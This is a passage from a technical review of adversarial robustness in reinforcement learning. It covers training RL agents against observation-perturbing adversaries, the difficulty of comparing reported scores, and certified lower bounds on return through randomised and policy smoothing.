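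### Training against a weaker adversary

BAR-PPO uses an adversary that leaves more of these paths open. It is based on bilevel adversarially robust policy optimisation (BARPO), which nests one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is to find the false observation that most changes the agent's action distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The outer problem is to improve the agent's return under those observations. At policy B, such an adversary might cause a large but fairly harmless change of action and leave a return of 2.5, so training could continue towards C.

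SA-PPO performs the same search, but it penalises any change of action, while BARPO lets the agent change its action as long as it still earns a high return. Li and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for choosing this search. If a gradient search for harmful observations changes the action distribution only slightly, the damage it does is at least proportional to the divergence, up to a small error.

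Training against the weaker adversary by itself raised the natural return by 75% to 156% compared with training against the strongest one. It also raised the lowest attacked return, by 4% on Hopper and by 61% to 209% on the other robots. BAR-PPO also adds the ordinary PPO objective to the training. To test whether this explained the gains, Li and colleagues added the same objective to training against the strongest adversary. On HalfCheetah and Ant, this raised the natural return slightly above BAR-PPO's, but BAR-PPO's attacked return was still nearly three times as high on HalfCheetah and more than twice as high on Ant.

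Without an attack, BAR-PPO's return is close to that of ordinary PPO, and higher on Hopper and Walker2d. Under attack, it still loses 34% to 64% of its return, whereas an ideal policy would lose nothing if the intrinsic SA-MDP's premise held for these robots. Its lead over SA-PPO is large on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, small on Hopper, and uncertain on Ant, where returns varied widely between episodes.

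*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) limits the adversary in another way when training agents to find routes without colliding. It computes perturbations against a frozen copy of an ordinary agent, applies them to only part of each training batch, and adds the SA-PPO penalty. Because the adversary stays the same while the agent learns, this avoids the cycles of alternating training. But the perturbations exploit the frozen agent's weaknesses, which the new agent may not share. The released agent is the version that scores highest under attack on separate validation tasks, not the one with the highest natural return.

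### Attacks that leave part of the reward within reach

The right attack strength for training also depends on where the agent is. An agent can recover from a large error in its reported position on a wide road, but the same error may be fatal on a narrow bridge. If the bridge is the only route, an agent that always falls off can't learn to cross it.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* adjusts the strength of the attack to each state. Let Q*(s, a) be the best possible return without an attack and Q_w(s, a) the best return that a policy adapted to the strongest attack could achieve. An attack preserves a fraction f of the reward if an agent adapted to it can still achieve at least

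Q_w(s, a) + f (Q*(s, a) − Q_w(s, a))

If the two returns are 10 and 2 and f is 0.6, the attack must leave a return of 6.8 within reach.

The fraction f also determines how cautious the agent becomes. Roughly, the agent learns to compare actions by f times their natural value plus 1 − f times their value under the strongest attack. In the earlier example, the bridge has a return of 10 and the detour 8, and the strongest attack reduces these to −10 and 7. With f = 0.6, the bridge is worth 2 and the detour 7.6, so the agent takes the detour. With f = 0.9, the bridge is worth 8 and the detour 7.9, so the agent crosses the bridge.

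Nobody can compute these values exactly for a neural network agent, so the method trains a critic to predict the return for every attack strength. At each step, the method finds the largest strength that preserves enough reward, then samples the strength it uses from a distribution based on that limit. It uses a slowly updated copy of the agent in place of the ideal adapted policy.

The experiments fine-tuned an existing HalfCheetah agent for 30 million steps. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength resisted that strength but did badly at much smaller or larger ones. Choosing the strength uniformly at random gave broader robustness. Training with an adaptive attack with f = 0.6 did better than both at every strength tested, and also kept a higher natural return. These results come from one robot and three training runs per setting. The main tests used a one-step gradient attack that doesn't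 plan ahead, so an agent could pass them and still be vulnerable to a learned adversary.

### Reusing old experience

ATLA needs many training episodes, partly because PPO learns only from episodes that the current policy has just played. Off-policy algorithms such as soft actor-critic (SAC) store past steps and reuse them many times. These algorithms work poorly with a learned adversary because the stored steps come from older versions of both the agent and the adversary.

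*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* presents a method, VALT, that needs no separate training for the adversary. The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's, so one critic can serve both. If the critic estimates Q_att(s, a), the agent's return after action a when attacks continue, then showing the agent o leads to an expected return of

U(s, o) = Σ π(a | o) Q_att(s, a)

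and the adversary prefers observations with a low U. Unlike the critic-based attack described earlier, this one includes the damage from later attacks.

VALT also makes the adversary choose partly at random. In one version, the adversary picks o from B(s) with a probability proportional to exp(−U(s, o)/τ) (omitting a term for the agent's own randomness). If two false observations lead to returns of 10 and 8, it picks the more harmful one 88% of the time when τ = 1 and 55% of the time when τ = 10. In a second version, the adversary has a fixed probability of showing the worst observation that a gradient search finds, and otherwise uses random noise.

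The table gives natural returns and the lowest returns under eight attacks. The last column shows whichever PPO-based agent did best under attack.

| Robot | SAC | SAC with penalty | VALT, soft choice | VALT, worst or random | Best PPO-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,199 / 2,979 | 3,237 / 2,947 | 3,228 / 2,986 | 3,297 / 3,212 | 3,484 / 1,806 |
| Walker2d | 5,866 / 337 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 5,604 / 4,981 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 4,579 / 3,791 |
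| HalfCheetah | 10,985 / −51 | 6,350 / 2,026 | 5,881 / 3,584 | 6,027 / 4,647 | 5,082 / 3,504 |
| Ant | 6,583 / −1,953 | 6,790 / 68 | 6,719 / 2,757 | 6,332 / 1,487 | 5,543 / 3,196 |

On Hopper, SAC without any defence did better under attack than every defended PPO agent, so the choice of learning algorithm can matter more than the defence. No defence was best in every environment. A simple penalty gave the highest return under attack on Walker2d but hardly protected SAC on Ant. Every defence reduced SAC's natural return by more than 40% on HalfCheetah, but by little or nothing on Walker2d and Ant.

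VALT used 3 million environment steps on Ant, compared with 10 million for PPO with a penalty and 20 million for ATLA. But it had the same difficulty as the earliest attempts at adversarial training. Training its soft version on Ant with only attacked observations failed because the agent became too pessimistic. An even mix of attacked and true observations generally worked well.

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) also avoids a separate adversary and extra steps. Its method estimates the worst-case return from ordinary training episodes by importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded actions that an attacked agent would take more often. The paper reports higher worst-case returns than earlier methods on simulated control tasks.

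### Why scores from different papers don't compare

The table lists the lowest returns under attack that three teams reported for the same methods. All three used the same perturbation limits, ε = 0.15 for Ant and 0.05 for Walker2d. The WocaR-PPO defence estimates the worst-case value of each action during training without running an adversary.

| Method and robot | Zhang and colleagues (2021) | Li and colleagues (2025) | *Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) |
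|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Ant | −872 | −3,107 | −404 |
| PPO with penalty, Ant | 2,511 | 2,355 | 3,196 |
| WocaR-PPO, Ant | – | 1,830 | −637 |
| ATLA with penalty, Ant | 3,765 | – | 2,408 |
| PPO with penalty, Walker2d | 2,908 | 997 | 281 |
| WocaR-PPO, Walker2d | – | 1,064 | 3,791 |

Li and colleagues found PPO with a penalty and WocaR-PPO about equally robust on Walker2d, while in the other 2025 comparison WocaR-PPO scored more than 13 times as high as PPO with a penalty. Each team trained its own agents, training runs vary a lot, and the attacks also differed. ATLA's score of 3,765 on Ant, reported by Zhang and colleagues in 2021, doesn't show that it is better than BAR-PPO, which scored 2,825, because Zhang and colleagues did not yet have PA-AD to test against.

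Agents compared in the same table may not face equally strong attacks. In the VALT comparison, SAC agents faced an attack that uses their own critic to find the action with the lowest Q. PPO agents have no such critic, so they faced the weaker attack on V instead. The Q attack did the most damage to the soft version of VALT on Ant. Without it, that agent's lowest score would have been 3,088, close to the 3,196 of PPO with a penalty.

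Attack tuning also affects how robust an agent appears. Andam and colleagues found that the best settings for a learned adversary differ between agents. If researchers tune an attack on an undefended agent and reuse the settings on a defended one, the defended agent may look robust only because the settings don't suit it. Researchers need to tune the attack separately for each agent, with equal effort.

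Tests are most likely to overstate a defence's strength when the attack ignores the defence. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence that leaves a DQN driving agent unchanged but passes its observations through three filters and averages the results. In a simulated motorway merge, FGSM cut the agent's score from 11.9 to 2.9, and the filters brought it back to 11.5. But the attack computed its gradients on the agent without the filters. An attacker who included the filters when computing gradients, or who planned over the whole episode, might do much more damage.

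## What can be proved about an attacked agent?

If an agent adds random noise to its own observations, researchers can prove a lower bound on its return that holds under every attack within a given budget, even if the attacker adapts during the episode. So far, the budgets are very small, especially for agents that play from images.

A proved lower bound of this kind is called a certificate. It holds even for attacks that nobody has invented yet, unlike the lowest score in a set of tests.

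### Guarantees for actions, values and returns

An action certificate gives a radius for one state, and no perturbation smaller than that radius changes the agent's action there. If the game is deterministic and the radius exceeds the attacker's limit ε at every step of an unattacked episode, the attack can't change the return, because each action stays the same and leads to the same next state. But if the attacker can change the action at step 40, the agent may enter states that nobody has checked, where the original episode's certificates from step 41 onwards don't apply.

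In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) dealt with such gaps by tracing every action sequence that an attacker with limit ε could cause and taking the lowest return among them. To find these sequences, they calculated how large a perturbation must be in each state before the second-best action becomes possible, then the third-best, and so on. The method requires a deterministic environment, and the number of sequences grows quickly; two possible actions at each of 20 steps, for example, give about a million. In Pong, the search gave a guarantee above zero only for a small range of perturbation sizes.

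A second kind of certificate concerns action-values. In CARRL, a defence by Lütjens and colleagues, the agent calculates the lowest value its network could output for each action, given any true observation within ε of the one it received. It then takes the action whose lowest value is highest. Kumar and colleagues object that this bounds only the network's estimate, not the return the agent earns. If the network wrongly values a left turn at 9 when the true return is −1, a certificate may show the estimate never falls below 8, but the agent will still earn −1 for turning left.

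A return certificate avoids both problems. It bounds the true expected return of the whole episode and lets individual actions change, which matters in a game like Pong, where many wrong moves do no harm. (The bound based on total variation distance also concerns the return, but it is usually too loose to help.)

### Randomised smoothing for a classifier

The return certificates in this section all build on randomised smoothing, which researchers first developed for image classifiers. A smoothed classifier labels many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every pixel, and returns the most common label. Let p_A be the probability of that label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then no perturbation with an ℓ₂ size below

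R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the answer. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 1.28σ.

The noisy copies form a round cloud of points centred on the image. A perturbation moves the cloud without changing its shape. If the perturbation is small, the old and new clouds overlap a lot, so a label that is very common in one can't be rare in the other.

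The worst case follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics. Among all regions that hold a share p of the old cloud, the one that holds the least of the new cloud consists of the points where the new cloud is thinnest relative to the old. For two round clouds of equal width, this relative density depends only on the position along the direction of the shift. The calculation therefore needs only one coordinate, even when the observation has thousands of pixels, and the worst region is everything on one side of a flat boundary.

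The same method certifies an agent's action at a single step. For a DQN, Wu and colleagues average the action-values over the noisy copies, but the certified radius then depends on the range of values the network can produce. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) gives an example in which the two best actions have average values of 3 and −3. With σ = 0.1 and 100 samples, the radius is 0.086 if values lie between −3.5 and 3.5, but only 0.007 if they lie between −10 and 10. The paper instead uses the share of noisy copies in which each action has the highest value, because this share always lies between 0 and 1.

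When actions are continuous, almost any perturbation changes the action slightly, so a certificate can only bound the size of the change. Sun and colleagues use the median of the actions over the noisy copies of the observation. A perturbation of ℓ₂ size σ cannot move this median outside the range between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the unattacked actions.

### Why the classifier's proof fails for agents

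The classifier's proof would work for a whole episode if the attacker fixed every perturbation in advance. The observations could then be joined end to end and treated as one long image, and the noise distribution would again shift as a whole. But the agent's first action reveals something about the noise in its first observation, and the attacker can use this when choosing the second perturbation, so the proof no longer applies.

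Suppose each observation is a single number, and the agent goes up if its first noisy reading is above the true value and down otherwise. The attacker raises the second reading by 1 if the agent went up and lowers it by 1 if the agent went down. Without an attack, a plot of the second reading against the first shows a round cloud. The attack moves the right half of the cloud up and the left half down. The classifier's proof does not apply here because it requires the new cloud to be a shifted copy of the old one.

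### The adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma

Kumar and colleagues proved a version of the lemma that covers such attackers. In their defence, policy smoothing, the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to each new observation and acts on the result. It draws the noise only once per step, so the defence takes almost no extra computation. The attacker may see all earlier states, actions and noise, but must choose each perturbation εᵢ before the agent draws the noise for that step. One budget covers the whole episode:

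√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + …) ≤ B

The proof simplifies the attacker in four stages.

1. **Remove the attacker's randomness.** As in the attacker's own MDP, some fixed choice always does at least as much harm as choosing at random.
2. **Compare whole episodes.** Take a complete record of an episode and divide its probability density under attack by its density without one. The environment and the agent respond in the same way to the same noisy observations, so their probabilities cancel. Only the noise terms remain, and the ratio is exp[Σ (2ηᵢ·εᵢ − ‖εᵢ‖²) / 2σ²], where ηᵢ is the total change to observation i, perturbation and noise together.
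3. **Merge the last two perturbations.** Let the attacker use up any leftover budget, and fix everything that happened before the last two perturbations. What remains is an ordinary round cloud that the attacker shifts by a known total distance. The worst-case probability depends only on this distance, not on how the attacker divides it between the two steps, so the attacker may as well spend it all on the earlier one.
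4. **Repeat back to the start.** The whole budget ends up on one number in the first observation. At that point the attacker has seen no noise and has nothing to adapt to, so the original lemma applies.

The lemma shows that an attacker that uses its whole budget on the first frame can do as much harm in the game most vulnerable to it as any attacker could do in any game. This is a worst-case result, and the same attack would be a poor one in Pong. The proof assumes nothing about the agent's network or memory, and it doesn't require the Markov property.

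### The bound on the return

In that worst game, the agent reaches its target exactly when the change to one number in its first observation is at most some threshold c. Without an attack the change is pure noise, so the probability of success is p = Φ(c/σ), which gives c = σΦ⁻¹(p). An attacker who adds B leaves room for noise of at most c − B. Under any attack with budget B, therefore,

P(target reached) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

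If p = 0.9 and B = σ, the lower bound is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − 1) ≈ Φ(0.28) ≈ 0.61. An agent that wins 90% of its noisy games therefore has at least a 61% chance of winning under such an attack.

The budget adds up as a square root. A perturbation of ℓ₂ size 0.05 on each of 100 frames uses

B = √(100 × 0.05²) = 0.5

The attacker could instead spend 0.25 on each of four frames or 0.5 on a single frame. In an episode four times as long, perturbations of 0.05 would use a budget of 1, which would lower the guarantee from 0.61 to 0.24 when σ = 0.5.

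Wu and colleagues obtained an equivalent formula for attacks of size ε on each of H steps, with ε√H in place of B. But Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) point out in *ReCePS* that the method of Wu and colleagues covers only attackers who don't adapt. Since the two formulas agree, the ability to adapt doesn't make the worst case worse.

To certify the average return, Kumar and colleagues apply the bound to every possible threshold and add up the results. Suppose an agent always scores 0, 1 or 2 points, with probability 0.98 of scoring at least 1 and probability 0.9 of scoring 2. Its average is the sum of these probabilities, 1.88. With B = σ, the two probabilities stay above 0.85 and 0.61, so the average stays above 1.46.

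### Certified results on four tasks

Kumar and colleagues calculated certificates from 10,000 noisy episodes per agent, at 95% confidence. They had trained each agent with the same kind of noise it would add later.

| Task | What the agent observes | Episode length | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Four measurements, over five frames | Up to 200 steps | Steps survived |
| Pong, one round | Screen images | About 100 steps | 1 for winning the point, otherwise 0 |
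| Freeway, hard mode | Screen images | 250 steps | Game score |
| Mountain Car | Position and velocity, over five frames | Up to 999 steps | 1 for reaching the goal, otherwise 0 |

The results were clearest in Cartpole and one-round Pong, where the smoothed agent's guaranteed return under any attack was higher than the return an undefended agent earned under one particular attack. The smoothed agent also had a certificate for Mountain Car, which certificates that require unchanged actions can't cover because the car's acceleration is a continuous action.

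In the Atari tests, Kumar and colleagues used a version of the game that sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random. Without this randomness, an agent could memorise a winning sequence of moves and ignore its observations, which would make it perfectly robust to attacks on them.

The method gave no useful certificate for a full game of Pong, played to 21 points. The proof allows for games in which one perturbation ruins all later rewards, but losing a point in Pong hardly affects the next one. To do the same damage in every round, an attacker needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, about 4.6 times as much for 21 rounds as for one. The agent can't tolerate a matching increase in noise.

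Kumar and colleagues also attacked the smoothed agents, which did much better than their certificates guaranteed. The researchers couldn't tell whether the certificates were too pessimistic or the attack was too weak.

### What the noise costs

The formula gives a stronger guarantee when σ is larger, but more noise also makes the agent play worse and so lowers p. Suppose one agent wins 95% of its games with σ = 0.1 and another wins 80% with σ = 0.2. Against an attack with a budget of 0.1, the first is guaranteed to win at least 74% of its games and the second at least 63%. With a budget of 0.3, the guarantees fall to 9% and 26%. The best σ therefore depends on the attack the designer expects, and also on the game. Wu and colleagues found that agents could play Freeway with a σ as high as 1, while 0.01 to 0.03 suited most agents in Pong.

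Sun and colleagues measured how much the noise lowers the returns of agents that had not trained with it. The table shows average natural returns over Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner, scaled so that an ordinary DQN scores 1.

| Agent | Without noise | With noise added after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 1.000 | 0.424 |
| SA-DQN | 0.949 | 0.345 |
| RADIAL | 0.926 | 0.310 |
| WocaR-DQN | 0.865 | 0.253 |

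Even the agents trained to resist attack lost most of their return, but most of this loss is avoidable. Sun and colleagues trained a second network to remove the noise before the observations reached an ordinary DQN, which brought the natural return back to 0.989. These denoised agents also had higher return certificates than the earlier smoothed ones. PPO agents on simulated robots tolerated noise much better to begin with, and an ordinary one's return fell only from 0.870 to 0.783.

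Their tests also show why a certificate is worth some loss of return. A standard gradient attack with ε = 0.05 lowered the new agent's score in Freeway only slightly, from 34 to 32. When Sun and colleagues included the agent's noise in the gradient calculation, the score fell to 6.6. Testing only the first attack would have made the agent look almost immune.

### Tighter calculations

Mu and colleagues instead calculate the certificate by using convex optimisation to find the lowest average return among all probability distributions over episodes within a set distance of the unattacked one. They report higher guarantees than those of Kumar and colleagues, mainly in Freeway, though the advantage shrinks as σ grows. The method also extends to ℓ₁ budgets and to attacks that replace a limited number of the agent's actions.

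The improvement is surprising because Kumar and colleagues had proved that their bound was the best possible for a single threshold. That bound is also the best possible for the average. In a one-step game where the return falls steadily as the first reading rises, an attacker who raises the reading by B reaches the bound at every threshold at once. Both methods use only the returns from noisy episodes, so with unlimited data neither could validly guarantee more than the attacked agent achieves in this game.

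The difference may therefore come from the safety margin, sometimes a large one, that each method adds for limited data. Suppose an agent wins all 10,000 of its noisy games. At 99% confidence, the general inequality that Kumar and colleagues use for whole distributions of returns gives p ≥ 0.984, which guarantees a 55% chance of winning at B = 2σ. A method designed for win-or-lose results gives p ≥ 0.9995, which raises the guarantee to about 90%. These margins matter most when B is large compared with σ, which fits the pattern that Mu and colleagues found.

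### Training for a larger certificate

Better training can raise the certificate itself. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, trained DQN agents to widen the gap between their two highest action-values on noisy observations. A wider gap makes it harder for a perturbation to change the action. For a target gap g, they add the penalty

λ max {0, g − [Q(s + δ, a₁) − Q(s + δ, a₂)]}

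where δ is the noise, a₁ and a₂ are the two best actions, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Adding it directly to ordinary DQN training made the network overestimate its values. CAMP therefore uses two networks. A reference network learns from rewards in the usual way, while the agent's own network imitates the reference network's preferences and widens the gap.

Wang and colleagues then certified the trained agents with Kumar and colleagues' method, so the guarantees don't depend on whether the training worked as intended. In the five-frame version of Cartpole with σ = 0.4, CAMP doubled the certified return for budgets between 0.2 and 1. It also gave clear gains in a motorway driving task and smaller ones in Atari games. Training took about twice as long in most tasks. One-round Pong, for example, took 28 hours of processor time instead of 13.

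Over 10,000 games of Cartpole, the smallest gap between the two best action-values was at most about 0.0002 for every agent in the comparison. Every agent therefore met at least one state where two actions nearly tied and a small perturbation could probably change which one it chose. A guarantee that requires every action to stay the same would fail at such a state, even if either action would keep the pole upright.

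Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended the certificates to designers who care about bad outcomes as well as the average. They replace the average return with

(1/β) log E[exp(βX)]

where X is the return and β is negative. For small β this is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance, so a more negative β penalises unpredictable returns more heavily. An equal chance of 0 and 10 has an average of 5, but with β = −0.2 it is worth only 2.8.

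Li and colleagues assume that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. This assumption is safer than it sounds because, by the adaptive lemma, no other attacker with the same budget can do more harm in the worst case.

The experiments suggest that cautious training also helps designers who care only about average return. In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, risk-averse agents generally had higher certified average returns than ordinary ones, particularly for large budgets. These certified returns rose as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 but fell at −0.8, where the agent had become too cautious.

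A maintenance task helps explain the pattern. An agent reads a machine's level of wear and decides when to service it. Each service costs 2, or 5 if the machine has reached the final stage of wear. Risk-averse agents service it earlier. Li and colleagues argue that a wrong reading is less likely to change such an agent's decision. Wrong decisions probably also cost it less, since an agent that skips a service at moderate wear usually gets another chance before the machine breaks down. However, an extremely cautious agent wastes money servicing a machine that is almost new.

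### How small the certified budgets are

In Atari games, CAMP's gains were most noticeable for whole-episode budgets of 0.04 to 0.25 in Pong, 0.15 to 0.4 in Freeway and up to 0.3 in Bank Heist, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Changing every pixel of one 84 × 84 frame by a single grey level, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store, takes a budget of 0.33. If an agent wins 90% of its games with σ = 0.1, the larger of the two noise levels in these tests, its guaranteed chance of winning under an attack of that size is 2%.

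An attacker who did the same to 100 frames would use a budget of 3.3. To keep a guarantee of 61% against this attack, the agent would have to win 90% of its games under noise with σ = 3.3, more than three times the range from black to white. Yet SA-DQN, which has no such certificate, kept its full score of 21 in Pong when a gradient attack changed pixels by up to one grey level in every frame.

More data or a better calculation can't close most of this gap, because the bound is the best possible for an arbitrary game. Larger certificates would need assumptions about the game, for instance that losing one point in Pong has little effect on the next.
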